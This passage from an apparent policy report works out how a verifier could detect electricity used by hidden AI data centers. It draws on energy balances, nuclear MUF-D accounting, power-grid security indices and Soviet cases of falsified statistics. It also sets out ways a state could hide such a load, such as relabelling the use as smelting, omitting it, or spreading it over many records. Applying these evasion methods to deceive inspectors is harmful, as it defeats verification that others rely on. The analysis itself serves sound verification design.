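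Grid losses are roughly 4% to 5% of electricity in China, around 5% in the United States and more than 15% in India. Utilities usually calculate them by subtracting the electricity they sold from the electricity they sent out, so the figure also includes electricity that was stolen or missed by faulty meters. If China reported a loss rate half a percentage point too high, the extra 52 TWh a year could conceal an average demand of about 6 GW. A small country with high losses can hide less than its loss rate suggests. The country in the UN's example loses a quarter of its 5.3 TWh, but overstating the rate by two percentage points would hide only 12 MW.

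Wind and solar curtailment is harder to estimate. *Built for backup, contracted to run* (Qin and Shearer, 2026) explains how CREA and Global Energy Monitor reached their estimate of 360 TWh for the first half of 2026. The researchers fitted regression models to the output Chinese wind and solar farms reported between 2020 and 2023 and to local weather, including wind speed and sunshine. The models predict how much the farms should produce in later weather, and a shortfall in actual output suggests curtailment.

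The result is that China wasted 26.1% of its potential wind and solar power. Howe and Varadhan (2026) reported for Reuters that official curtailment rates for the same six months were 8.6% for solar and 9.1% for wind. At those rates, curtailment would have been about 100 TWh, so the official figures leave out roughly 260 TWh. Myllyvirta also thinks reported curtailment is far too low. In March the government stopped publishing monthly figures by province, and he suggests it may be revising how it measures curtailment.

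The models could also be wrong, for example because farms built since 2023 may stand in poorer locations than older ones. If the predictions were 5% too high, the estimate of curtailment would be about 65 TWh too high, equal to a steady load of 15 GW. Curtailed electricity is never generated, so it causes no mismatch in an energy balance, but a state could hide a data center's wind power by reporting it as curtailed.

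Estimates of data center electricity use are even less reliable. Worldwide estimates for 2020 range from 196 to 1,200 TWh, and *Building accurate energy use statistics for data centers* describes the two methods behind them, which fail for different reasons. Bottom-up estimates multiply the number of server racks by how full they are, how hard the servers work and how much extra power the building needs. Servers may be almost idle or fully busy, and cooling and other overheads add about 10% to the servers' electricity use in the best data centers but more than 100% in some small ones. Errors in these factors multiply, so an estimate that is 30% too high on each of three factors is more than twice the true value.

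Top-down estimates start with electricity that utilities have measured. This avoids most of those assumptions, but analysts still have to guess the data centers' share of commercial use.

The table converts these gaps into steady loads, using 4.1 million tonnes of coal a year for each gigawatt.

| Figures compared | Gap | Equivalent load |
|---|---|---|
| China's coal use in 2010, provinces and nation | 747 million tonnes | 182 GW |
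| The same for power stations only | About 15 million tonnes | Under 4 GW |
| China's coal use in 2020, provinces and nation | 591 million tonnes | 144 GW |
| World data center use in 2020, highest and lowest estimates | 1,004 TWh | 115 GW |
| China's curtailment in the first half of 2026, estimated and official | About 260 TWh | 60 GW |
| China's generation and consumption in 2025 | 207 TWh | 24 GW |

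### False alarms and missed detections

The alarm level is the size of discrepancy above which the verifier investigates. If it is too low, ordinary errors will cause false alarms that honest states have to explain, and if it is too high, the verifier will miss real hidden loads. For a given quality of data, reducing one kind of mistake increases the other.

Suppose a verifier compares a state's reported electricity generation with an independent estimate, and that when the state reports honestly, the yearly difference averages zero and follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely it varies. The difference will exceed 1.645σ in about 5% of honestly reported years, so a verifier who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate sets the alarm level at 1.645σ.

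A hidden load shifts the whole curve upward. If the load exactly equals the alarm level, ordinary errors will push the total below that level in half of all years, and the verifier will miss the load in those years. To be caught 95% of the time, the load has to exceed the alarm level by 1.645σ, which makes it about 3.3σ in total.

Avenhaus, Beedgen and Neu (1980), in *Verification of Nuclear Material Balances*, give the general formula, which they wrote for nuclear inspectors:

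- Probability of detection = Φ(M/σ − 1.645)

M is the missing amount, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets. The 1.645 applies to a 5% false-alarm rate and would be 2.33 for a 1% rate.

### The smallest load a verifier could see

For a nation that uses 10,000 TWh a year, about as much as China, an assumed standard deviation of 1% in the comparison is 100 TWh. The alarm level is then 164 TWh, and a hidden load must use 329 TWh a year, or about 38 GW running continuously, to be caught 95% of the time. In a province that uses 500 TWh a year, the same percentage error means that a load of about 1.9 GW would be caught 95% of the time.

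The 1% error is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. The table shows the smallest load that a verifier would detect 95% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Assumed error (one standard deviation) | Nation using 10,000 TWh | Province using 500 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.8 GW | 0.19 GW |
| 0.5% | 19 GW | 0.94 GW |
| 1% | 38 GW | 1.9 GW |
| 2% | 75 GW | 3.8 GW |
| 5% | 188 GW | 9.4 GW |

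An error of 1% is probably optimistic for a comparison of electricity with fuel. When Guan, Shan and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of China's emissions, they used a standard deviation of 5% for the fuel that power and heating plants burn. A comparison of metered electricity with other metered electricity might have an error below 1%.

With a 1% error, a national check has almost no chance of finding one large data center. A hidden 1 GW would raise the probability of an alarm in a given year from 5% to 6%, and a hidden 10 GW would raise it to 22%. China's entire stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 would have drawn perhaps 5 GW, so the 38 GW threshold is far more than the country could then have been hiding. A check of the province would catch the same 1 GW 54% of the time.

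If few states cheat, most of the alarms from even a good check can be false. Suppose a verifier checks 100 states and one hides a load large enough to be caught 95% of the time. The verifier will probably catch it, but will also get about five false alarms from the other 99, so only about one alarm in six will be real.

A state can also choose the size of its hidden load after working out the alarm level. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. They assume that an operator who steals material will do it in the way that is hardest to detect, and they choose the inspection plan that performs best against that strategy.

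### Stable errors, repeated years and several tests

If a mismatch stays the same every year, the verifier can subtract it and look for changes. Suppose most of the 1% error is a fixed bias, perhaps because the survey always misses the same small power plants, and only 0.3% varies from year to year. Once ten years of records had established the normal mismatch, the smallest load the verifier could reliably detect would fall from 38 GW to about 12 GW in the 10,000 TWh nation, and to 0.6 GW in the province.

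This works only for a load that appears after those ten years. If a data center was already running during that period, the verifier would count its electricity use as part of the normal gap and subtract it. The bias also has to stay fixed, but the gap between China's provincial and national figures has varied. It halved between 2003 and 2004, for example.

Adding up several years of data also makes smaller hidden loads detectable, because a steady hidden load pushes the discrepancy in the same direction every year while random errors partly cancel. If all the errors are random, the smallest detectable load is divided by the square root of the number of years, so it falls from 38 GW after one year to 17 GW after five.

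Some errors persist, however. Avenhaus and colleagues separate the random error of each measurement from the calibration error that all measurements with the same instrument share. For N measurements, they calculate:

- Variance of the total = N × (random error)² + N² × (shared error)²

More measurements reduce the random part of the error as a percentage of the total, but not the shared part. If the 1% error consisted of a random 0.8% and a shared 0.6%, the two would combine to 1% in a single year because their squares add. Over five years the detectable load would fall only to 26 GW, and no number of years would bring it below 22 GW.

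Emissions estimates have the same problem. Guan, Shan and colleagues ran 20,000 simulations with random errors in fuel use and emission factors, and put the uncertainty in China's 2019 emissions at about ±3.5%. Yet the provincial figures gave a total 11.1% higher. Random errors across many sectors largely cancel in a simulation, but consistently under-reporting coal lowers the total.

Each extra test gives an honest state another chance to set off an alarm. A verifier who checks 30 honest provinces separately, with a 5% false-alarm rate for each, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in any given year. To keep the overall rate at 5%, the rate for each province must fall to about 0.17%. If every province used 500 TWh, this would raise the smallest detectable load in each from 1.9 to 2.6 GW. That is still far below the 38 GW threshold for the whole nation, provided the state puts its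 data centers in one province.

Averaging estimates of the same generation from different records can reduce the error. If two estimates have independent errors of 1%, their average has an error of 0.7%, which would lower the national threshold from 38 to 27 GW. An emissions inventory derived from the coal figures doesn't count as a second estimate, because it shares their errors.

### Material unaccounted for

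Nuclear inspectors have worked with alarm levels since the 1970s, and they deal with operators who might falsify their books. The operator of a nuclear plant measures the uranium or plutonium that enters, leaves and remains in storage. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency then remeasure a random sample. Material unaccounted for, or MUF, is the amount that the books say should be present minus the amount the operator measures:

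- MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is almost never exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. Avenhaus and colleagues think the name is misleading, since usually nothing is missing. For electricity, the closest equivalent is the statistical difference, with generation and imports counted as receipts and everything consumers use counted as shipments.

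Avenhaus and Nakicenovic (1975), in *Material Accountability and Its Verification*, describe two ways for an operator to steal material. The operator can take a small amount without changing any records and hope that the loss looks like measurement error. The MUF test guards against this. The operator can also falsify records so that the books balance, and then MUF is close to zero however much is missing. Omission and relabelling in electricity accounts work the same way as falsified records.

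### Adding the inspector's own measurements

To catch falsified records, inspectors calculate a second quantity, D, from the difference between the operator's figures and their own. If they have checked n of the N items in a group, they scale up the result:

- D = (N/n) × the sum of (reported amount − inspector's measurement)

Amounts that leave the plant or remain in stock count as negative, as they do in MUF. The inspectors calculate D for each group of items and add the results. They can then subtract the total from MUF to correct the operator's balance for the errors and false entries they found. The result estimates how much is really missing.

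Suppose a province generates 500 TWh and hidden data centers use 16 TWh of it. The table leaves out measurement errors and grid losses, and all its figures are in TWh.

| What the state does | Reported generation | Reported use | MUF | D | MUF − D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the data centers out of use but reports true generation | 500 | 484 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Omits them from both generation and use | 484 | 484 | 0 | −16 | 16 |
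| Relabels their use as a smelter's, and the verifier measures only generation | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relabels their use as a smelter's, and the verifier also measures the smelter | 500 | 500 | 0 | −16 | 16 |

With omission, the reported accounts balance, so MUF is zero, but the verifier measures 16 TWh more generation than the state reported, so D is −16. Subtracting D from MUF gives the missing 16 TWh. The result is the same however the state divides the hidden load between a visible mismatch and false records. If it falsified only half the amount, for example, MUF would be 8 and D would be −8, which still gives 16.

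When a state relabels its electricity use, the check works only if the verifier measures the falsified entry. Measuring every power plant in the country would not reveal that electricity reported as going to a smelter actually went to a data center.

Another advantage of MUF − D, according to Avenhaus and colleagues, is that the operator's own systematic errors cancel out. If the operator's scales read 1% high, the error appears equally in MUF and in D. This removes the operator's incentive to exaggerate how inaccurate the plant's instruments are in order to persuade inspectors to accept a higher alarm level. A state could similarly exaggerate the errors in its energy statistics, citing the 14% revision to China's coal use as a precedent for a generous margin of error.

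The precision of MUF − D depends instead on the inspectors' instruments and on how much they measure. The paper gives examples in which 5 kg of uranium is missing and the false-alarm rate is 5%. MUF has a standard deviation of about 2.9 kg, so if the operator falsified nothing, a MUF test would detect the loss 54% of the time. If the operator falsified the records to hide the whole loss, the MUF test would detect it only 5% of the time, no more often than it raises a false alarm. MUF − D would detect it 56% of the time with fairly precise inspections, but only 19% when the spread in D is nearly twice as large.

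Inspectors still need the MUF test. If they only compared records with their own measurements, an operator could report everything truthfully and inspectors would miss the loss, which would show up only in the balance. Running the tests separately also helps inspectors locate a problem. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic preferred separate tests partly for this reason, with further investigation whenever either raised an alarm.

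Separate tests can miss a loss that a combined test would catch. In *The Use of (D,MUF) and Maximum-Likelihood Methods for Detecting Falsification and Diversion*, Goldman and Beedgen (1982) compared separate tests with one that measures how well honest behaviour explains both results together. In one case, the missing amount was three standard deviations and false records covered two thirds of it. When the operator and inspector measured with equal precision, the separate tests caught the loss 38% of the time and the combined test 88%. The separate tests did badly because the operator had split the loss into two parts, each too small to stand out.

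All these methods get weaker when inspectors check only a few items. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that calculated detection probabilities can then be far too optimistic. The result depends on whether the sample happens to include the falsified items, and the usual formulas assume a smoother spread of errors.

If the state understates the output of five of a province's 100 power plants and the verifier checks ten plants at random, the chance of picking at least one of the five is 42%. Raising that chance to 95% would require checking 45 plants. If the state falsified only one plant's figures, the verifier would have to check 95 plants for the same chance of picking it. If the state spread the understatement over all 100 plants, every sample would include false figures, but each error would be so small that it might pass as measurement error.

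The main difficulty in applying this to electricity is getting independent measurements. Nuclear inspectors have a legal right to enter declared plants. A verifier of electricity accounts might get permission to install meters at power plants, or might have to rely on coal exporters' records and satellite measurements, which are less precise. Even nuclear material accounting covers only material the state has declared. A verifier could pick power plants at random from the state's official list, but a private gas plant that supplies a hidden data center wouldn't be on it.

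## Counting how many records a false figure would have to change

A state can falsify a figure without creating a discrepancy by changing several records so that they still agree. A verifier can work out in advance how many records the state would have to change and use that number as a score, with a higher score meaning that the accounts are harder to falsify.

To calculate the score, the verifier lists the linked records as numbers and writes the ties between them as linear equations, such as "generation minus all uses equals zero". A false account changes each record by some amount, which is zero for any record the state leaves alone. The true records satisfy the equations, so the false ones satisfy them only if the changes do too. For example, if a state cuts one user's reported consumption by 8.76 TWh, it must also cut reported generation or raise other reported uses by the same amount.

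The score is the smallest number of records that can change together under three conditions:

- The changes satisfy every equation.
- The data center's own record changes by the full hidden load.
- Independent records don't change, because the state can't alter them.

A score of one means the state can falsify the record without changing any others. If no set of changes meets all three conditions, the state can't hide the load without leaving a mismatch.

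### The security index of a power grid

Power engineers use the same count to judge how well a grid's meters resist false data. The grid's control center receives readings from many meters, some of them faulty. Its software works out the power flows that best fit the readings, and raises an alarm if the readings are too far from that fit. A single faulty reading usually triggers the alarm, but false readings that agree with each other don't, because they describe a different, physically possible set of flows.

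In *On Security Indices for State Estimators in Power Networks*, Sandberg, Teixeira and Johansson defined a meter's security index as the smallest number of readings, including its own, that would have to change together to falsify that meter's reading without raising the risk of an alarm. They worked through an example grid with four substations and five meters.

| Meter | Readings it has to agree with | Security index |
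|---|---|---|
| Flow from substation 2 to 4 | None | 1 |
| Power entering at substation 1 | The flows from 1 to 2 and from 1 to 3 | 2 |
| Flow from substation 1 to 3 | Power entering at 1 and the flow from 1 to 2 | 2 |
| Flow between substations 1 and 2, metered at both ends | The meter at the other end, power entering at 1 and the flow from 1 to 3 | 3 for each meter |

A false reading from the meter at substation 1 would require changing only one other reading, even though the software uses four of the five readings to estimate that meter's value. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the usual analysis of redundancy is a poor guide to security. Similarly, a figure in energy accounts may be easy to falsify even if it appears in many cross-checks.

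Grid operators can use the index to decide which meters to protect, for instance by encrypting their signals. In *On the Exact Solution to a Smart Grid Cyber-Security Analysis Problem*, Sou, Sandberg and Johansson (2012) represent a protected meter as one whose change must be zero. A verifier should treat an independent record the same way.

An operator can rule out every consistent falsification in this model by protecting enough meters. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* proves that it is necessary and sufficient to protect a set of "basic measurements", from which the operator could calculate all the other readings. The number required equals the number of unknown quantities in the grid model, which can be several hundred in a large grid, according to Dán and Sandberg in *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems*.

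An operator who can't protect that many meters can secure the most important quantities first. Bi and Zhang (2013) prove in *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* that a group of protected meters secures a quantity if and only if the operator could calculate it from those meters alone.

Blocking only the smallest falsifications can require protecting far fewer meters than blocking all of them. Sanjab, Saad and Başar (2018), in *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks*, studied a standard test grid with 14 substations and 17 meters. The smallest consistent falsification changed two readings. Protecting three meters ruled out any falsification that changed fewer than three readings, but ruling out every consistent falsification required protecting 13 meters.

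Calculating the index can take a long time for a large grid. In *Efficient Computations of a Security Index for False Data Attacks*, Hendrickx, Johansson and colleagues (2012) proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as grids grow. They did find a fast exact method for grids where every flow has a meter. Computing time doesn't matter much for energy accounts, because they are small. Fifty linked entries contain about 2.1 million possible groups of five, and an ordinary computer can test them all.

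### One hidden gigawatt in eleven records

Suppose a country gets all its electricity from coal and trades none with its neighbours. The four equations for electricity, fuel burned, fuel supply and emissions link the eleven records in its accounts. The table shows the changes that would hide a 1 GW data center for a year, ignoring the small effect on grid losses.

| Record | Omission | Relabelling as smelting |
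|---|---|---|
| Data center's electricity use | −8.76 TWh | −8.76 TWh |
| Smelters' electricity use | 0 | +8.76 TWh |
| Other users' electricity use | 0 | 0 |
| Grid losses and power plants' own use | 0 | 0 |
| Generation | −8.76 TWh | 0 |
| Coal burned in power plants | −4.1 Mt | 0 |
| Carbon dioxide from power plants | −6.9 Mt | 0 |
| Coal mined | −4.1 Mt | 0 |
| Coal imported | 0 | 0 |
| Coal added to stocks | 0 | 0 |
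| Coal for other uses | 0 | 0 |
| **Records changed** | **5** | **2** |

A state that hides electricity use by omission has to change five records. It must falsify at least one coal entry, but it can choose which, because understating mine output or imports, inventing an addition to stocks, or overstating other uses would work equally well. If the emissions figure is derived from other records, the state has to make only four of the changes itself.

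Relabelling changes only two records, both outside the fuel and emissions equations. If the state leaves the electricity in the broad row for services, where balances usually put data centers, it can leave the table unchanged and alter only the description of one customer in the utility's files.

A state will presumably choose the easier lie, so these accounts as a whole score two, not five. In a country that runs on hydropower, the coal and emissions records would not need changing, so omission would also require only two changes, to the data center's use and to generation.

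### Which independent records raise the score

The verifier can recalculate the score with different records held fixed. The results for the coal-powered country suggest that fuel checks are less useful than one might expect.

| Records the verifier holds independently | Changes needed for omission | Changes needed for relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 |
| Coal imports | 5 | 2 |
| Coal imports and mine output | 5 | 2 |
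| Generation | Impossible | 2 |
| Generation and all six coal and emissions records | Impossible | 2 |
| Smelters' use, other users' use and losses | 5 | Impossible |
| Generation, smelters' use, other users' use and losses | Impossible | Impossible |

An exporter's record of its coal shipments doesn't change the score, because the state can falsify its figures for stocks or mine output instead. The record does remove one option, and a country with no coal mines has few others. But the verifier would have to confirm all four entries in the coal supply equation to make omission impossible, whereas a single independent measurement of generation would be enough.

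With eleven records linked by four equations, the state can choose seven numbers freely, so a verifier with seven well-chosen independent records could rule out every consistent falsification. But seven independent figures covering generation, emissions and all five coal entries would not be enough. Several of them repeat the same information and none constrains how consumption is divided, so the state could still relabel consumption by changing only two records.

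According to Bi and Zhang's result, four true records are enough for a verifier who cares only about the data center: generation, the smelters' use, other users' use and losses. Subtracting the last three from generation gives the data center's consumption. But the record of other users' use may combine readings from millions of meters.

If the verifier can get only one independent record, generation is probably the best choice. It rules out omission, which no single figure for electricity use or fuel supply can do. It doesn't raise the overall score, because relabelling still takes two changes. There are also far fewer power plants to meter than customers. In the model, independently measuring coal burned or power-plant emissions would work equally well, but outsiders can measure those much less precisely.

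### Checking a sector against what it makes

A verifier can make relabelling harder by linking a sector's electricity use to its physical output. Aluminium suits this well because smelting uses a lot of electricity per tonne. *The international aluminium association issues a report on the life cycle inventory*, published by the Chinese metals information service SMM, gives 2019 averages of 14.27 MWh per tonne worldwide and 13.53 MWh in China.

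At the Chinese rate, a state that reports 8.76 TWh as smelting has to account for about 647,000 tonnes of metal. That would be 1.4% of China's aluminium output, although the electricity is less than 0.1% of the country's electricity consumption. According to the *Industry Report for Project 618* (2025) by CRU, a commodities consultancy, each tonne of aluminium takes roughly 1.9 tonnes of alumina, a white powder refined from bauxite ore, and each tonne of alumina takes about 2.5 tonnes of bauxite. The invented metal would therefore need 1.2 million tonnes of alumina, made from 3.1 million tonnes of bauxite.

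These ties add three equations to the accounts:

- Smelters' electricity use = 13.53 MWh × tonnes of aluminium made
- Aluminium made = aluminium sold + aluminium added to stocks
- Alumina bought + alumina taken from stocks = 1.9 × aluminium made

To relabel the data center as a smelter, the state must now change five records instead of two: the data center's electricity use, the smelters' electricity use, the amount of aluminium made, the metal's destination and the alumina's source. If the state claims that a domestic refinery supplied the alumina, it must also change the refinery's output and a bauxite entry, for a total of seven.

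Some of these entries would be awkward to falsify in China. China couldn't plausibly report exporting the invented metal as ingots, because CRU puts its ingot exports in 2024 at only 360,000 tonnes, and foreign customs offices would have no record of the extra shipments. Invented alumina stocks would also look odd, since the industry has little room to store alumina. A worldwide shortage of about one million tonnes helped push alumina to a record price in 2024, so analysts might question an extra 1.2 million tonnes of demand that had no effect on the market.

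Other entries are easier to falsify. Smelters sold about 72% of China's aluminium in liquid form in 2024, usually to plants within 10 km, so most of the metal never passes through a port. Imports met around 77% of the country's bauxite demand that year, mainly from Guinea and Australia, whose export records the state can't change. But China also mined 61 million tonnes of bauxite, and overstating that figure by 5% would cover the 3.1 million tonnes.

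The most useful independent record in this chain is the tonnage of aluminium made. Once the verifier knows it, the equations determine how much electricity the smelters used, so the state cannot attribute the data center's electricity to them. If the verifier knew only the alumina purchases, the state could claim that the smelters had also used up their stocks.

### Room for invented output

The verifier can compare reported output with what the country's smelters could produce, even without an independent count of the metal. The table uses 2025 estimates from Merrill's *Aluminum* (2026), a US Geological Survey summary. It converts unused capacity into a steady load at the world average of 14.27 MWh per tonne.

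| Country | Output, million tonnes | Capacity, million tonnes | Load that unused capacity could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.66 | 1.31 | 1.06 GW |
| Australia | 1.50 | 1.73 | 0.37 GW |
| Russia | 3.90 | 4.08 | 0.29 GW |
| Iceland | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.21 GW |
| Canada | 3.30 | 3.31 | 0.02 GW |
| China | 45.0 | 45.0 | None |

The United States has the most room for a false figure because half its smelting capacity is idle. But it has only six smelters, two of which are shut, one since 2022 and the other since 2024. A verifier could visit all six and would quickly notice if a supposedly busy smelter was closed.

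China has no spare capacity on paper, since its government caps the industry at 45 million tonnes a year. But the cap is not a precise physical limit. Mysteel's *NBS* (2026) reports that official output slightly exceeded it in 2025, at 45.02 million tonnes. Outside estimates of 2024 output also differ, with CRU giving 43 million tonnes and Merrill 44 million. Both figures are rounded, but a difference of a million tonnes would equal about 1.5 GW of smelting.

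A state could claim that its smelters use more electricity per tonne than they do, instead of reporting metal they never made. Spreading 8.76 TWh over China's entire output would raise the reported average from 13.53 to about 13.73 MWh per tonne, still below the world average. If China reported the world average instead, the difference would hide an average load of 3.8 GW.

Such a difference can have many innocent causes. Hasanbeigi and Springer (2025), in *Aluminum Climate Impact 2025*, attribute differences between countries partly to plant age, efficiency, how fully a plant runs, and what each country includes in its figures. The International Aluminium Institute's *Primary Aluminium Smelting Energy Intensity* excludes electricity for casting and for making carbon electrodes, so a meter covering a whole site may legitimately show more. The institute also relies on voluntary company reports,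 supplemented by estimates and other outside sources for China.

Checking each smelter separately makes this lie much harder to hide. A smelter making 500,000 tonnes a year uses about 6.8 TWh, so adding the electricity used by a 1 GW data center to its figures would more than double its apparent use per tonne. To keep the increase at each smelter to 2%, the state would have to falsify the electricity records of about 65 smelters of this size.

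### Errors, unequal costs and shared keepers

The count assumes that the records are exact, but the state has to change a record only if leaving it alone would create a mismatch above the alarm level. The existing gap between China's generation and consumption figures for 2025 is nearly 24 times what a 1 GW data center uses. The state could remove the data center from the consumption figures, change nothing else, and nobody would notice the mismatch, so the real score for one gigawatt in China is one, even for omission.

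In a country that uses 50 TWh a year, the same load is 17.5% of the total. A coal-powered country of that size would probably have to make all five changes. The verifier should therefore calculate the score for a particular load and a particular alarm level. Sandberg and colleagues extended their measure in a similar way, to cover false readings that don't fit together perfectly but raise the risk of an alarm only slightly.

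The count also treats all records as equally hard to change, though revising a stock estimate might take one official and falsifying the output of dozens of mines would involve many people. A verifier could weight each record by how hard it is to change, then look for the set of changes with the lowest total weight instead of the one with the fewest records.

The size of each change matters too. Sandberg and colleagues proposed a second index that sums the sizes of the changes. In their test grid, many overlapping meters forced the changes to be large, but not necessarily numerous. A state might prefer many small changes to a few large ones. It could assign 20 MW of a hidden gigawatt to each of 50 factories, which would change 51 records instead of two but might make every one of them look normal. A high count is therefore reassuring only if the changes would also be large enough to detect.

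When one organisation keeps several records, a single order may be enough to change them all. Dán and Sandberg allow for this by counting all the meters that report through the same substation controller as one. By that rule, relabelling counts as one change if the same utility keeps the accounts of both the data center and the supposed smelter. Omission is easier if a company mines coal and burns it in its own power plants, since it can falsify the mining, fuel and generation figures together. CRU estimates that China's aluminium companies generated 54.5% of their own electricity in 2024, so one company often holds the records of both the power plant and the smelter.

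Shared record-keeping can also help the verifier. Dán and Sandberg found that protecting whole controllers, which each handle several meters, secures a grid with far fewer installations than the grid has unknown quantities. Independent auditors at one large utility could similarly protect many records from alteration at once.

Finally, the count covers a single year, so it misses that some lies, such as an imaginary coal stockpile, get harder to keep up over time. Sandberg and Teixeira (2016), in *From control system security indices to attack identifiability*, generalised the index from static systems to ones that change over time and are subject to outside disturbances. A verifier could adapt that approach to accounts covering several years.

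### Which lies get harder

Cross-checks make it considerably harder to leave electricity use out of the accounts in a country that burns fuel for power and is small enough for the hidden load to stand out. They also make it harder to pass a data center off as an industry whose output can be counted, especially when the verifier has figures for each plant. In a very large country, national checks barely hinder either deception for a load of one gigawatt.

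Cross-checks are least effective against a state that books the hidden electricity to offices, shops or grid losses. Floor space and staff numbers only roughly indicate how much electricity an office should use, and grid losses produce nothing that can be counted. Linking one industry's electricity use to its output doesn't make these entries harder to falsify, so the lowest score for the accounts as a whole stays at two or below.

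An output check is therefore more useful the more of the country's electricity it covers. Aluminium smelting uses about 6% of China's electricity, so the state could attribute a hidden load to many other users. In Iceland, smelting uses more than half. Fuel checks are nearly useless there because the country runs on hydropower and geothermal energy, but disguising a 100 MW data center as a smelter would require reporting about 61,000 tonnes of aluminium that was never made, equal to 8% of national output. After checking the smelters, the verifier could concentrate on the much smaller group of users whose electricity use can't be checked against a product.

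## What coordinated falsification has cost states

The number of records a state must change is only a rough guide to how hard it is to falsify its accounts. The state must also tell the people who keep those records what to write, make sure their figures agree, and repeat this every year. The best evidence on how much trouble this causes comes from the Soviet Union, which published false figures on some subjects for decades and whose archives researchers have since been able to read.

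### Bergson's case for trusting Soviet statistics

When the American economist Abram Bergson was recalculating Soviet national income from official data, he had to decide whether the data were worth using. He concluded in 1953 that the Russians "seem generally not to resort to falsification in the sense of free invention" (quoted in Rosefielde 2003, *Tea Leaves and Productivity*). He also doubted that they kept two sets of books, with true figures for the government and false ones for everybody else.

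This view rested on the figures' use in planning. Soviet planners allocated steel, coal and other goods using "material balances", tables that set the supply of each good against its uses, much like an energy balance. If a table included steel that didn't exist, some factory would go without. The CIA's *Validity of Soviet Economic Statistics* makes the same point and adds that the government punished falsification severely because it needed accurate data from its enterprises. *Knowns and Unknowns*, a study of Soviet output data, quotes the economist Ely Devons: "Without statistics there can be no planning." A government that published invented figures would also have needed true ones, and keeping the two sets apart would have involved officials throughout the planning system.

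Grid operators have to match generation to demand from moment to moment, so they need to know how much power a large data center draws even if the government hides it from a verifier. A state that leaves this load out of its accounts therefore still has an accurate record of it somewhere, which an inspector might find or an employee might copy.

Bergson's cautious claim covered only falsification by the central government. He accepted that factories and farms falsified figures locally. He also noticed that nearly all the defects in the data made the Soviet economy look better, so the leadership at least tolerated them.

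Rosefielde thinks the argument was more of a hunch than a proof. The official Soviet growth rate between 1928 and 1937 was 16.7% a year, but Bergson calculated 11.9% from more detailed official data. Over nine years, an economy would quadruple at the official rate and grow to 2.75 times its original size at Bergson's. Bergson mainly blamed the way officials priced new products. Detailed figures can evidently be usable even when the total a government builds from them is badly misleading.

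Bergson and others also found that the published Soviet wage bill was much smaller than the full one. Economists were still working on that mismatch half a century later, in *Closing the "Bergson Gap"* (2004). Bergson accepted the official defence budget until 1975, when Western intelligence learned that it was false.

The archives mostly support his main point. According to the Hoover Institution, an American research center that holds many Soviet documents, the leadership generally did not keep one set of numbers for publication and another for itself. When it wanted to hide something, it usually published part of the truth or nothing at all. The exceptions included the 1932 harvest, the 1937 population and military spending.

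In 1934 Stalin announced that the Soviet Union had 168 million people, about 8 million more than his statisticians' estimate. The 1937 census counted 162 million. *The Failure of Demographic Statistics* (Tolts, 2001) reports that the government suppressed that census, held another in 1939, and raised the new count from 167.6 million to about 170.6 million. It also reports that the state executed three successive heads of the statistical office between 1937 and 1939 and arrested many other statisticians. The final exaggeration was under 2%, but the state had held two censuses and lost many of the people who knew how to run one.

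### Managers who matched their books

Local falsification was far more common. Factory and farm managers earned bonuses for meeting production targets, so many reported goods that didn't exist. They usually needed accomplices, because the customer would notice that the goods hadn't arrived. Harrison (2010), in *Forging Success*, examined 59 trials from 1946 and 1947 and 88 cases that Communist Party investigators confirmed between 1943 and 1962. In the cases with a recorded figure, the average fraud covered a shortfall of a fifth to a quarter of the target.

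In 1960, farms in the Ovruch district of Ukraine couldn't supply the potatoes they owed. Local officials arranged for the state purchasing office to issue receipts for 2,000 tons, supposedly in storage until spring, and to pay the farms 340 rubles a ton. In spring there were no potatoes, so the farms "bought them back" at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton. The farms lost 720,000 rubles, and workers in eastern Ukraine went hungry. The buyer's and seller's books agreed, so an auditor who compared them would have found nothing wrong without also checking the farms' bank balances, which would have shown a loss that was hard to explain. Hidden electricity use might leave a similar financial trace, since a smelter that pays for a data center's power has to get the money from somewhere.

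The British economist Alec Nove proposed a "law of equal cheating" in 1956. He saw no reason for managers to falsify more in one year than in another, so he expected fraud to inflate the level of reported Soviet output but not its growth. A verifier makes the same assumption by subtracting a country's usual mismatch and looking only for changes.

Harrison's evidence contradicts the law. The party's cases came in waves that peaked during the Second World War, in 1952, and in 1960, and the frauds were larger in years with more cases. If investigators had just become stricter, they should have caught more small frauds in those years. The last wave came during Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's campaign to match American meat consumption, when provinces counted some of the same meat more than once. A verifier who sees a mismatch grow should therefore check whether local officials have recently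 received an ambitious target.

Harrison also infers that groups of three to five were best at avoiding detection. A smaller group couldn't cover every record, and a larger one was more likely to include someone who would talk. Only six of the trials had three to five defendants, compared with 37 with one or two, and he suspects that other groups of three to five were never caught. The evidence is indirect, and the pattern is weaker in the party's investigations, where about 40% of cases involved groups of that size.

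These Soviet managers were deceiving their own government, whose planners, prosecutors and party investigators were supposed to catch them. Even so, they usually faced mild penalties. Party investigators settled four out of five cases with a transfer to another post or something lighter, and whistleblowers could expect retaliation. A state that hides a data center would have the equivalent officials on its side, so it could probably make false records match even more easily.

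### The Soviet defence budget

The closest precedent for a hidden data center is the Soviet defence budget, which the government falsified to influence arms control negotiations. In the 1970s and early 1980s, the published budget put defence spending at 17 to 18 billion rubles a year. On 30 May 1989, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that defence spending for that year was 77.3 billion rubles, almost four times the 20.2 billion the government had previously admitted.

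Harrison (2003), in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, explains how Soviet officials hid defence spending. The published defence figure mainly covered the running costs of the armed forces. Officials put weapons and military research under the national economy heading, among subsidies and investment, so the money stayed in the total budget and only its stated purpose changed. In 1989 this relabelled spending was 57.1 billion rubles, nearly three quarters of the announced defence total.

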